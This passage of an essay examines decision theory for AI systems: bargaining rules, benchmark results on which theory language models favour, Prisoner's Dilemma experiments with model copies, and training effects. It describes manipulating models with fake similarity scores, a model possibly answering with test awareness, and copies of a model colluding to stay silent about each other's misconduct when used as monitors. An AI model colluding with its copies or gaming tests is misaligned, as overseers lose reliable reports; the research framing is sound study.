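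Schwarz's Procreation example is a bigger problem for this defence. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under the theory, he should therefore have children. An agent who follows causal decision theory has none and is happier.

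The same commenter objects that this line of fathers has to start somewhere. The first had no father who reasoned this way, so he had no such reason to have children. And if the father's choice is only likely to match the son's, following the theory still makes the son more likely to exist. Schwarz replies that he can't see any statistical sense in which functional agents do better here. Whether they do depends on whether the average includes people who were never born, since among those who exist, the functional agents are the miserable ones.

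### When both sides commit

A logical agent facing a causal proposer in the Ultimatum Game can demand $9 of the $10 and get it, provided the proposer can read its code. Two logical agents can't both get $9. Suppose each can either hold out for $9 or give way, with these payoffs for the agent on the left:

| | Other holds out | Other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out | $0 | $9 |
| Give way | $1 | $5 |

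Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Let h be the probability that the other agent holds out. Holding out is worth 9(1 − h) dollars, and giving way is worth h + 5(1 − h) = 5 − 4h. Holding out is better when h is below 80%. If both agents hold out 80% of the time, neither can gain by changing. They average $1.80 each, and in 64% of games they both get nothing.

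Each agent would like to commit first and have the other find out and adapt. But an agent that reads its opponent's code may discover that the opponent has already committed, which leaves the agent that read the code with $1. It might therefore prefer not to read the code. Arbital counts this as a sign that something has gone wrong, since information shouldn't make an agent worse off.

Logical decision theory solves the problem for exact copies, which get nothing if both hold out and $5 each if both give way. It does not clearly help agents that reason differently from each other. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that being updateless doesn't help either. If, to protect its bargaining position, each of two updateless agents ignores the other's demand, they are playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and they may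 start with different beliefs about which of them is likely to give way.

### Refusing only some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to resist low offers without always ending up with nothing. Suppose a responder thinks $5 is fair. If it rejected everything below that, it would get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought $4.99 was fair. If it accepted everything, proposers would offer it $1. Instead, it accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

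p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The proposer keeps 10 − q dollars if the responder accepts. Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly $5 whatever it offered. The exponent makes low offers slightly worse than that. The table compares the rule with how often people accepted each offer in an experiment that the reference page *ultimatum game* describes:

| Offer | Rule accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | People accept | Proposer's average against people |
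|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

Under the rule, the proposer gains nothing by offering $4 instead of $5, and loses very little if it does so by mistake. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a reason not to punish low offers more severely, which is that they may be honest errors.

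Proposers can use a similar rule. If a responder has committed to reject anything below $9, the proposer can offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the responder averages no more than $4.95. The rule can also discourage threats. In the earlier game with a third move that costs both players $100, a threatened agent could cooperate 98.8% of the time and use the third move 1.2% of the time. The threatener would then average about $1.76, less than the $2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

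Agents that follow these rules still waste money when they disagree about what is fair. When one offers the other $4, both get nothing 17% of the time. Yudkowsky suggested the rule after Stuart Armstrong proved that no solution to a related problem both avoids all waste and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Nobody has derived the rule from a formal decision theory, or shown how an agent should work out what is fair.

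The penalty for a low offer is also so small that a few responders who accept anything, as causal agents do, can cancel it out. Offering $1 yields $9 from them and about $4.97 from everyone else. If proposers can't tell responders apart, offering $1 therefore beats offering $5 when more than about 0.7% of responders accept anything. Even a few causal agents can thus give proposers a reason to make low offers to everyone, including responders who follow the rule. A steeper penalty would help, and *ultimatum game* suggests that this may be why people reject low offers so often.

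### DiGiovanni's objections

DiGiovanni thinks that people who expect Yudkowsky's rule to settle bargaining between powerful AI systems assume one of two things. The first is that nearly all such systems will adopt the rule. But two systems can follow the same decision theory and still differ in how they describe a problem, which evidence they notice, and what they expect of strangers, so one system's decision to be fair doesn't determine what the other will do.

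The second is that the other side will respond to the rule by making its best offer. DiGiovanni questions this. An agent that follows the rule doesn't adapt its policy to the other side's demands, because it doesn't want to be exploitable. The other side might refuse to adapt for the same reason, especially if it expects most agents to give in to an unconditional demand.

This objection doesn't show that the rule is a bad choice. Against a proposer who always offers $1, a responder that follows the rule averages 55 cents. It would get $1 by accepting every time, but following the rule gives other proposers less reason to do the same. DiGiovanni argues that the rule can't guarantee a deal, but he doesn't expect extreme demands to be normal, since they are riskier than fair ones.

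He criticises a second proposal of Yudkowsky's, in which agents that disagree make concessions. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of deals, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. They meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than a fight, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Clippy, which doesn't share human values, bargaining with a human-aligned AI called Friendly. Clippy thinks Friendly will probably back down if the alternative is a costly fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly has less to fear from disagreement and may demand more, so Clippy refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part. But to check that promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is harder to verify than an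 ordinary commitment.

Causal agents, like logical agents, can install the refusal rule if they do so before the other side reads their code. DiGiovanni argues that they then get the benefit of a commitment without accepting logical decision theory in general. Logical agents have the largest advantage when there was no earlier chance to commit, but in bargaining that is also when they can be least sure that their restraint will affect the other side.

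### When a causal agent's stubbornness pays

Sometimes the rival agents adapt to the causal agent. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, devised a game in which two logical agents play alongside a third agent that you design. The two logical agents can read your agent's code but can't rewrite their own. The organiser then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player knows whom it faces. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

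Suppose you submit a causal agent, which always defects. Each logical agent has an even chance of facing it or the other logical agent. If the logical agents cooperate, each averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If they defect, each gets 1. So they cooperate, and your agent gets 6 whenever it plays. If you had submitted a third logical agent, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got 5.

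With these payoffs, logical agents keep cooperating until the chance of facing a causal agent exceeds 80%. But a logical agent that enters a game with two causal agents gets no cooperation from them.

A comment on *another attempt to explain udt* describes a similar problem in bargaining, which it calls the "stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligences dividing $10 would presumably take $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9, knowing that it will predict the demand and settle for $1. The human gets more because they can't respond to what the superintelligence does.

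The logical agents could threaten to defect if you submit a causal agent. If you believed them, you would submit a logical one. But carrying out the threat would lower each one's payoff by 1.5 on average, and you could try to commit to submitting a causal agent whatever they threaten, so both sides would again be racing to commit first.

A logical agent could instead treat stubbornness differently depending on where it came from. According to *ultimatum game*, you should sometimes refuse a robot that somebody built to demand $9, but you shouldn't refuse a field's harvest because it is too small. A causal agent might be like the robot or like the field. Giving way to it rewards the choice if somebody chose it for its stubbornness, but if nobody did, holding out just wastes money.

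In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says he is no longer sure that updateless decision theory is on the right track, and he thinks it has replaced one big open problem with many. His game is a serious difficulty for anyone who recommends that every agent adopt logical decision theory, because the agent you submit does better by staying causal.

But the causal agent wins only because its opponents can't tell when they are facing it. If they could recognise it, they would defect against it and cooperate with each other, and it would get a payoff of 1 in every game.

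## Whether powerful AI systems would reason causally, and what it would cost them

In Dai's game, you decide whether the agent you submit will reason causally. The developer of a language model may never make this decision deliberately, because the model's ways of reasoning come from its training text and from whatever the developer rewards in later training. The leading models of 2026 mostly favor causal decision theory's rivals in their answers, but their choices don't always match those answers, and researchers have already trained one model to give more causal answers.

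### What models say

Most of the evidence comes from DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote them by hand. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the 537 questions have a correct answer, and random guessing gets 40% of those right. A typical question with a correct answer asks what causal decision theory would recommend in a given situation. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box, and have no correct answer. Epoch AI therefore leaves them out of the score and separately records how often a model gives the evidential answer.

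The scored questions have become almost too easy: *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. The best models know what each theory recommends, but their scores don't show which theory they favour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces an earlier finding that models with a better understanding of the theories give evidential answers more often. Models also show better understanding and give more evidential answers when they think more before answering. The DTBench team has since found that a model's score correlates with its preference for non-causal answers, at 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

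This doesn't show that good reasoning leads away from causal decision theory. Anthropic's newer models are also its more capable ones, so anything the company changed over the years could produce the same pattern. For example, it might have trained them on more text from online forums where logical decision theory is popular. The DTBench team found evidence against one simple explanation, that all models lean the same way and the weaker ones get confused. A model's overall score helped predict whether it would give the evidential answer in a particular scenario, even after allowing for how well it understood that scenario.

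DTBench also can't easily distinguish an evidential model from one that follows logical decision theory, because the two theories agree on nearly all of its questions. Anthropic looked at Mythos 5's written reasoning and found 102 cases in which the model worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that the functional and evidential answers were the same, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the functional answer matched the causal one, and it chose that answer 10 times. On this evidence, Mythos 5 leans more towards functional than evidential decision theory.

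In Evidential Blackmail, one of the 12 cases, Mythos 5 refused to pay for the same reason a logical agent would. But it also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted which answer the question presumably expected. It may have simply given that answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested could have played a part. The counts also rely on Mythos 5's own understanding of functional decision theory, since nobody had labelled the questions with the answers that theory gives.

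An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, is harder to classify. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an online review of that model's system card, one of DTBench's makers discusses 17 questions on which the model didn't consistently give the evidential answer. Evidential and functional decision theory agree on 13 of them, so the model was departing from both. On only two do the theories clearly disagree because a functional agent is updateless.

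The count leaves out 16 other questions that test more than one thing. In one, an AI assistant notices that the agent its user is programming will behave more causally than evidentially, and the model must decide whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. DTBench counts this as the causal answer, but someone could give it without any view on decision theory.

Models give a clearer answer when asked directly which decision theory is correct. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. But in one informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the ordinary way, and took only one when the tester told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

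In another informal test, from early 2026, seven major models were asked for their "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. Three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max) and four were American (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). They weren't copying the most popular answer among professional philosophers, which was two boxes, chosen by about 39% in a 2020 survey.

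The tester then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and the other models that answered still took one. With this prize, people who take one box average $991 against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and people who take both average $1,010. Evidential and logical agents should therefore also take both, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok did this calculation, found that taking both boxes paid more, and still took one. Its choice looks more like a habit than the result of applying any of the three rules.

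The same test included the smoking lesion, and every model that answered chose to smoke, as both causal and logical agents do. But the test was small, with few samples per model, and two of the models could draw on preferences saved in the tester's accounts.

### How models treat players like themselves

A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem matters less than what it does when it actually faces a copy or a predictor. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each of eleven similarity levels.

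When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

This is roughly what an evidential player would do. In the earlier twin Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating has a higher average payoff than defecting when the two players' choices match more than 75% of the time. Many of the models instead treated the score, b, as the chance that the other player would copy their move, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2b on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better whenever b is above 50%.

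Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning. Maximising their own payoff was an important reason throughout, and concern for the players' total payoff hardly appeared, which suggests that the models weren't simply being nice. The argument that similar players would reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases.

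The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, including 100%, and tended to reason like a causal agent, treating the other player's move as something it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher similarity, a pattern no decision theory would recommend. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

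Even the models that cooperated often took little account of what the similarity score measured. The researchers sometimes told the models that the score came from comparing sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls, which gives no evidence of how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally disregarded such a score, and they too sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

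A model that reasons in a roughly evidential way can also be exploited. Someone who sends it a fake similarity score of 100% and then defects gets 3 points, while the model gets none. This trick doesn't work on a causal agent, because it ignores similarity when it chooses. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate models in real use.

They also tried genuine similarity scores, based on how similarly each pair of models answered four sets of test questions. In this game, each player gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. Players averaged about 1.7 when the score came from questions about morality or personality, 1.4 when it came from Newcomb-like problems, and 1.02 when it came from very hard academic questions, on which the models' answers differed most. Two models' answers to Newcomb-like problems are presumably the best guide to how they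 will play this game, but the models' choices depended on the size of the score and very little on which questions it came from.

It is hard to infer from these results which decision theory a model follows. Kimi K2.6 cooperated reliably with a player it was told was identical, but in a different experiment its willingness to cooperate with a copy varied between prompts. A model that calls functional decision theory correct could still reason causally in a negotiation where nobody mentions decision theory. In all these tests, the models played for imaginary points or money. None of the tests pitted a model against a predictor who had read its weights and could profit from the forecast, which is the situation that matters most for an agent whose code others can read.

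### Why training might favour one rule

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that building an AI that follows a given decision theory is a separate problem from working out which theory is right. The decision theory a language model follows depends heavily on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and developers strengthen whatever led to high scores.

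Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen that reinforcement learning may push models towards causal decision theory, because many of its methods select the actions that cause the model to score well. A 2026 experiment shows how this can happen when a model plays against copies of itself. Researchers had Kimi K2.6 play Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2, so each got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected.

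For each of 32 prompts, the researchers sampled 16 attempts at every step of training. They scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15, and strengthened the ones that beat the group's average. Suppose that 8 of the 16 cooperate:

- A cooperating attempt meets 7 cooperators among the other 15, so it averages 2 × 7/15 − 1 = −0.07.
- A defecting attempt meets 8 cooperators, so it averages 2 × 8/15 = 1.07.
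- The average for the whole group is 0.5.

Training therefore strengthens defection in this and any other mixture of cooperators and defectors. As cooperation disappears, the group's average falls towards 0, although it would be 1 if every attempt cooperated. The training method holds the other attempts fixed when it evaluates each one, just as a causal agent holds its twin's choice fixed.

Although the model was trained on only one type of game, after 70 steps its answers about decision theory had also shifted. When asked which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and only 2 moved the other way. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20.

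But the change may be superficial. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where logical decision theory is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, the trained model still answered no every time. Its reasoning seems to have led it back to the conclusion that cooperation was rational.

The researchers also chose a design to show the effect with as few resources as possible. They think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games like this, and that the pressure may be much weaker in more varied settings with several agents. Developers might also be able to reverse the effect with further training.

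A commenter who prefers functional decision theory thinks that even an agent that follows that theory should probably defect in this experiment. This seems plausible if the agent cares about being reinforced by training. Training reinforces an attempt only if it scores above the group's average. When all 16 attempts make the same choice, they all score the average, so mutual cooperation earns them no more reinforcement than mutual defection.

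Small changes to the scoring would have reversed the result. If the researchers had scored each attempt by the two players' combined points, cooperating would have added 1 point whatever the other player did. The model could still have reasoned causally, since the training might only have taught it to care about its copy's points, which is how Schwarz would repair a causal agent. If the researchers had instead let a single attempt decide both players' moves, cooperating would have scored 1 and defecting 0, and the training would have rewarded the model for treating its copy's choice as its own.

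Training against predictors raises a similar problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 result about programs that learn how much reward each action tends to bring. If the rewards depend on a program's whole policy, the program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all optimal given that the program follows it, and it may never settle at all. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the program's policy but can't tell what the program will do on a particular occasion. Whatever the policy, the program finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it can't settle on taking only one.

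Aryal and colleagues built a different kind of agent, based on infra-Bayesianism. It can hold several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, and otherwise took both. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher average payoff exactly when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%.

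However, the researchers had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn them. It took one box because its calculation let the prediction vary with the policy it was considering. The experiment shows that a working agent can be built this way, but not that an agent would learn from experience that its choices were being predicted.

We don't yet know which influence will be stronger in more powerful systems. Anthropic's newer models have presumably had more reinforcement learning than its older ones, yet their stated views are less causal. That is mild evidence against the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models causal. But developers have only begun to train large numbers of agents together, and the Kimi experiment suggests that how they score those agents could matter a great deal.

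### How much a causal system could lose

Soares and Fallenstein worry that a very capable system might make a bad decision at a critical moment, with catastrophic results. They don't expect it to correct the underlying fault, because it would judge any correction by its existing standard. Some of DTBench's creators argue that predictors could take so much of a causal system's resources that it would be effectively unaligned, whatever its goals were. They add that causal systems would miss opportunities for mutually beneficial cooperation.

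Others are much less worried. One commenter is over 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence would do well even if it started out reasoning causally. The argument for this view is that such a system would foresee most of the danger and could make commitments to protect itself from anyone who did not yet have the information needed to predict it. Some accept that the problem is real but think it can wait.

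For a causal system to lose a great deal in the ways described so far, several things have to go wrong together:

- Someone can predict the system well enough for the scheme in question.
- The predictor has something to gain, as a blackmailer or a rival in a negotiation does.
- The predictor has the right code, or some other information that reveals what the system will do. If the system has repaired itself, this means information from before the repair.
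- Neither the system nor its developer has already made a commitment that removes the opportunity.

The system would have many potential exploiters, so at least one might be able to succeed even if any particular one probably could not. To take invented figures, if each of these conditions independently had a 30% chance of holding for a particular exploiter, all of them would hold less than 1% of the time. With 100 potential exploiters whose chances were also independent, the chance that at least one could succeed would be about 56%.

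They probably wouldn't be independent. A commitment that the developer installs before release could stop all 100 at once, and a leak of the system's weights could help all 100. The conditions also affect each other, because a system that controls a fortune gives people a reason to study it and steal its code, which makes a capable predictor more likely. So I doubt that anyone can justify a figure as high as 99%, though these points don't make a catastrophe likely.

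The size of the loss also matters. The operators of a large system would notice a seller who wins 25 cents at a time long before she bankrupted it, and they could forbid it to buy her boxes. A catastrophe would need a single decision with enormous stakes, such as a response to blackmail over something irreplaceable, or a one-time bargain between powerful AI systems over resources that they will then hold permanently. In such a bargain, a causal system that accepted a tenth of the gains, like the responder who takes $1 out of $10, might have no chance to renegotiate.

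The argument for waiting relies partly on AI systems becoming good enough at philosophy to help. Cooper and colleagues describe a related hope that AI will do much of the conceptual work needed to manage its own risks. They measure progress with an index that combines DTBench, a test of logical consistency, and a test of how well models judge arguments on subjects including decision theory. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that in about a year models would start to reach the limit of the test on judging arguments.

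However, a system that is good at decision theory won't necessarily adopt a better decision theory. A causal system could answer every scored question on DTBench correctly and still decline the free patch in Retro Blackmail. It would recognize that a logical agent would accept the patch, but conclude that accepting was a mistake. So AI systems may help people choose a decision theory for later systems, but we can't rely on a causal system to use the same knowledge to change itself.

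Developers may have reason to want models to keep some causal reasoning. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards evidential decision theory may be better at cooperating with one another, even without communicating. This could make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them, but harder for developers to use one copy of a model to monitor another. Suppose two copies monitor each other, and both would prefer that neither reported the other's misconduct. A causal monitor will report if it has even a small reason to, while an evidential one might stay silent because its silence is evidence that its copy will too.

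There is also no finished alternative to causal decision theory. One commenter on a recent defence of functional decision theory thinks that telling Claude to follow that theory exactly would probably be dangerous while its main problems remain unsolved, and would prefer to explain to the model what a good decision theory should achieve. A narrower option is for developers to train a model, before releasing it, to refuse to give in to threats and to keep its promises, and to check that it does so when nobody has mentioned decision theory. This would protect the model against many of the threats described here, though not against every predictor, and nobody would first have to decide whether two-boxers are right.
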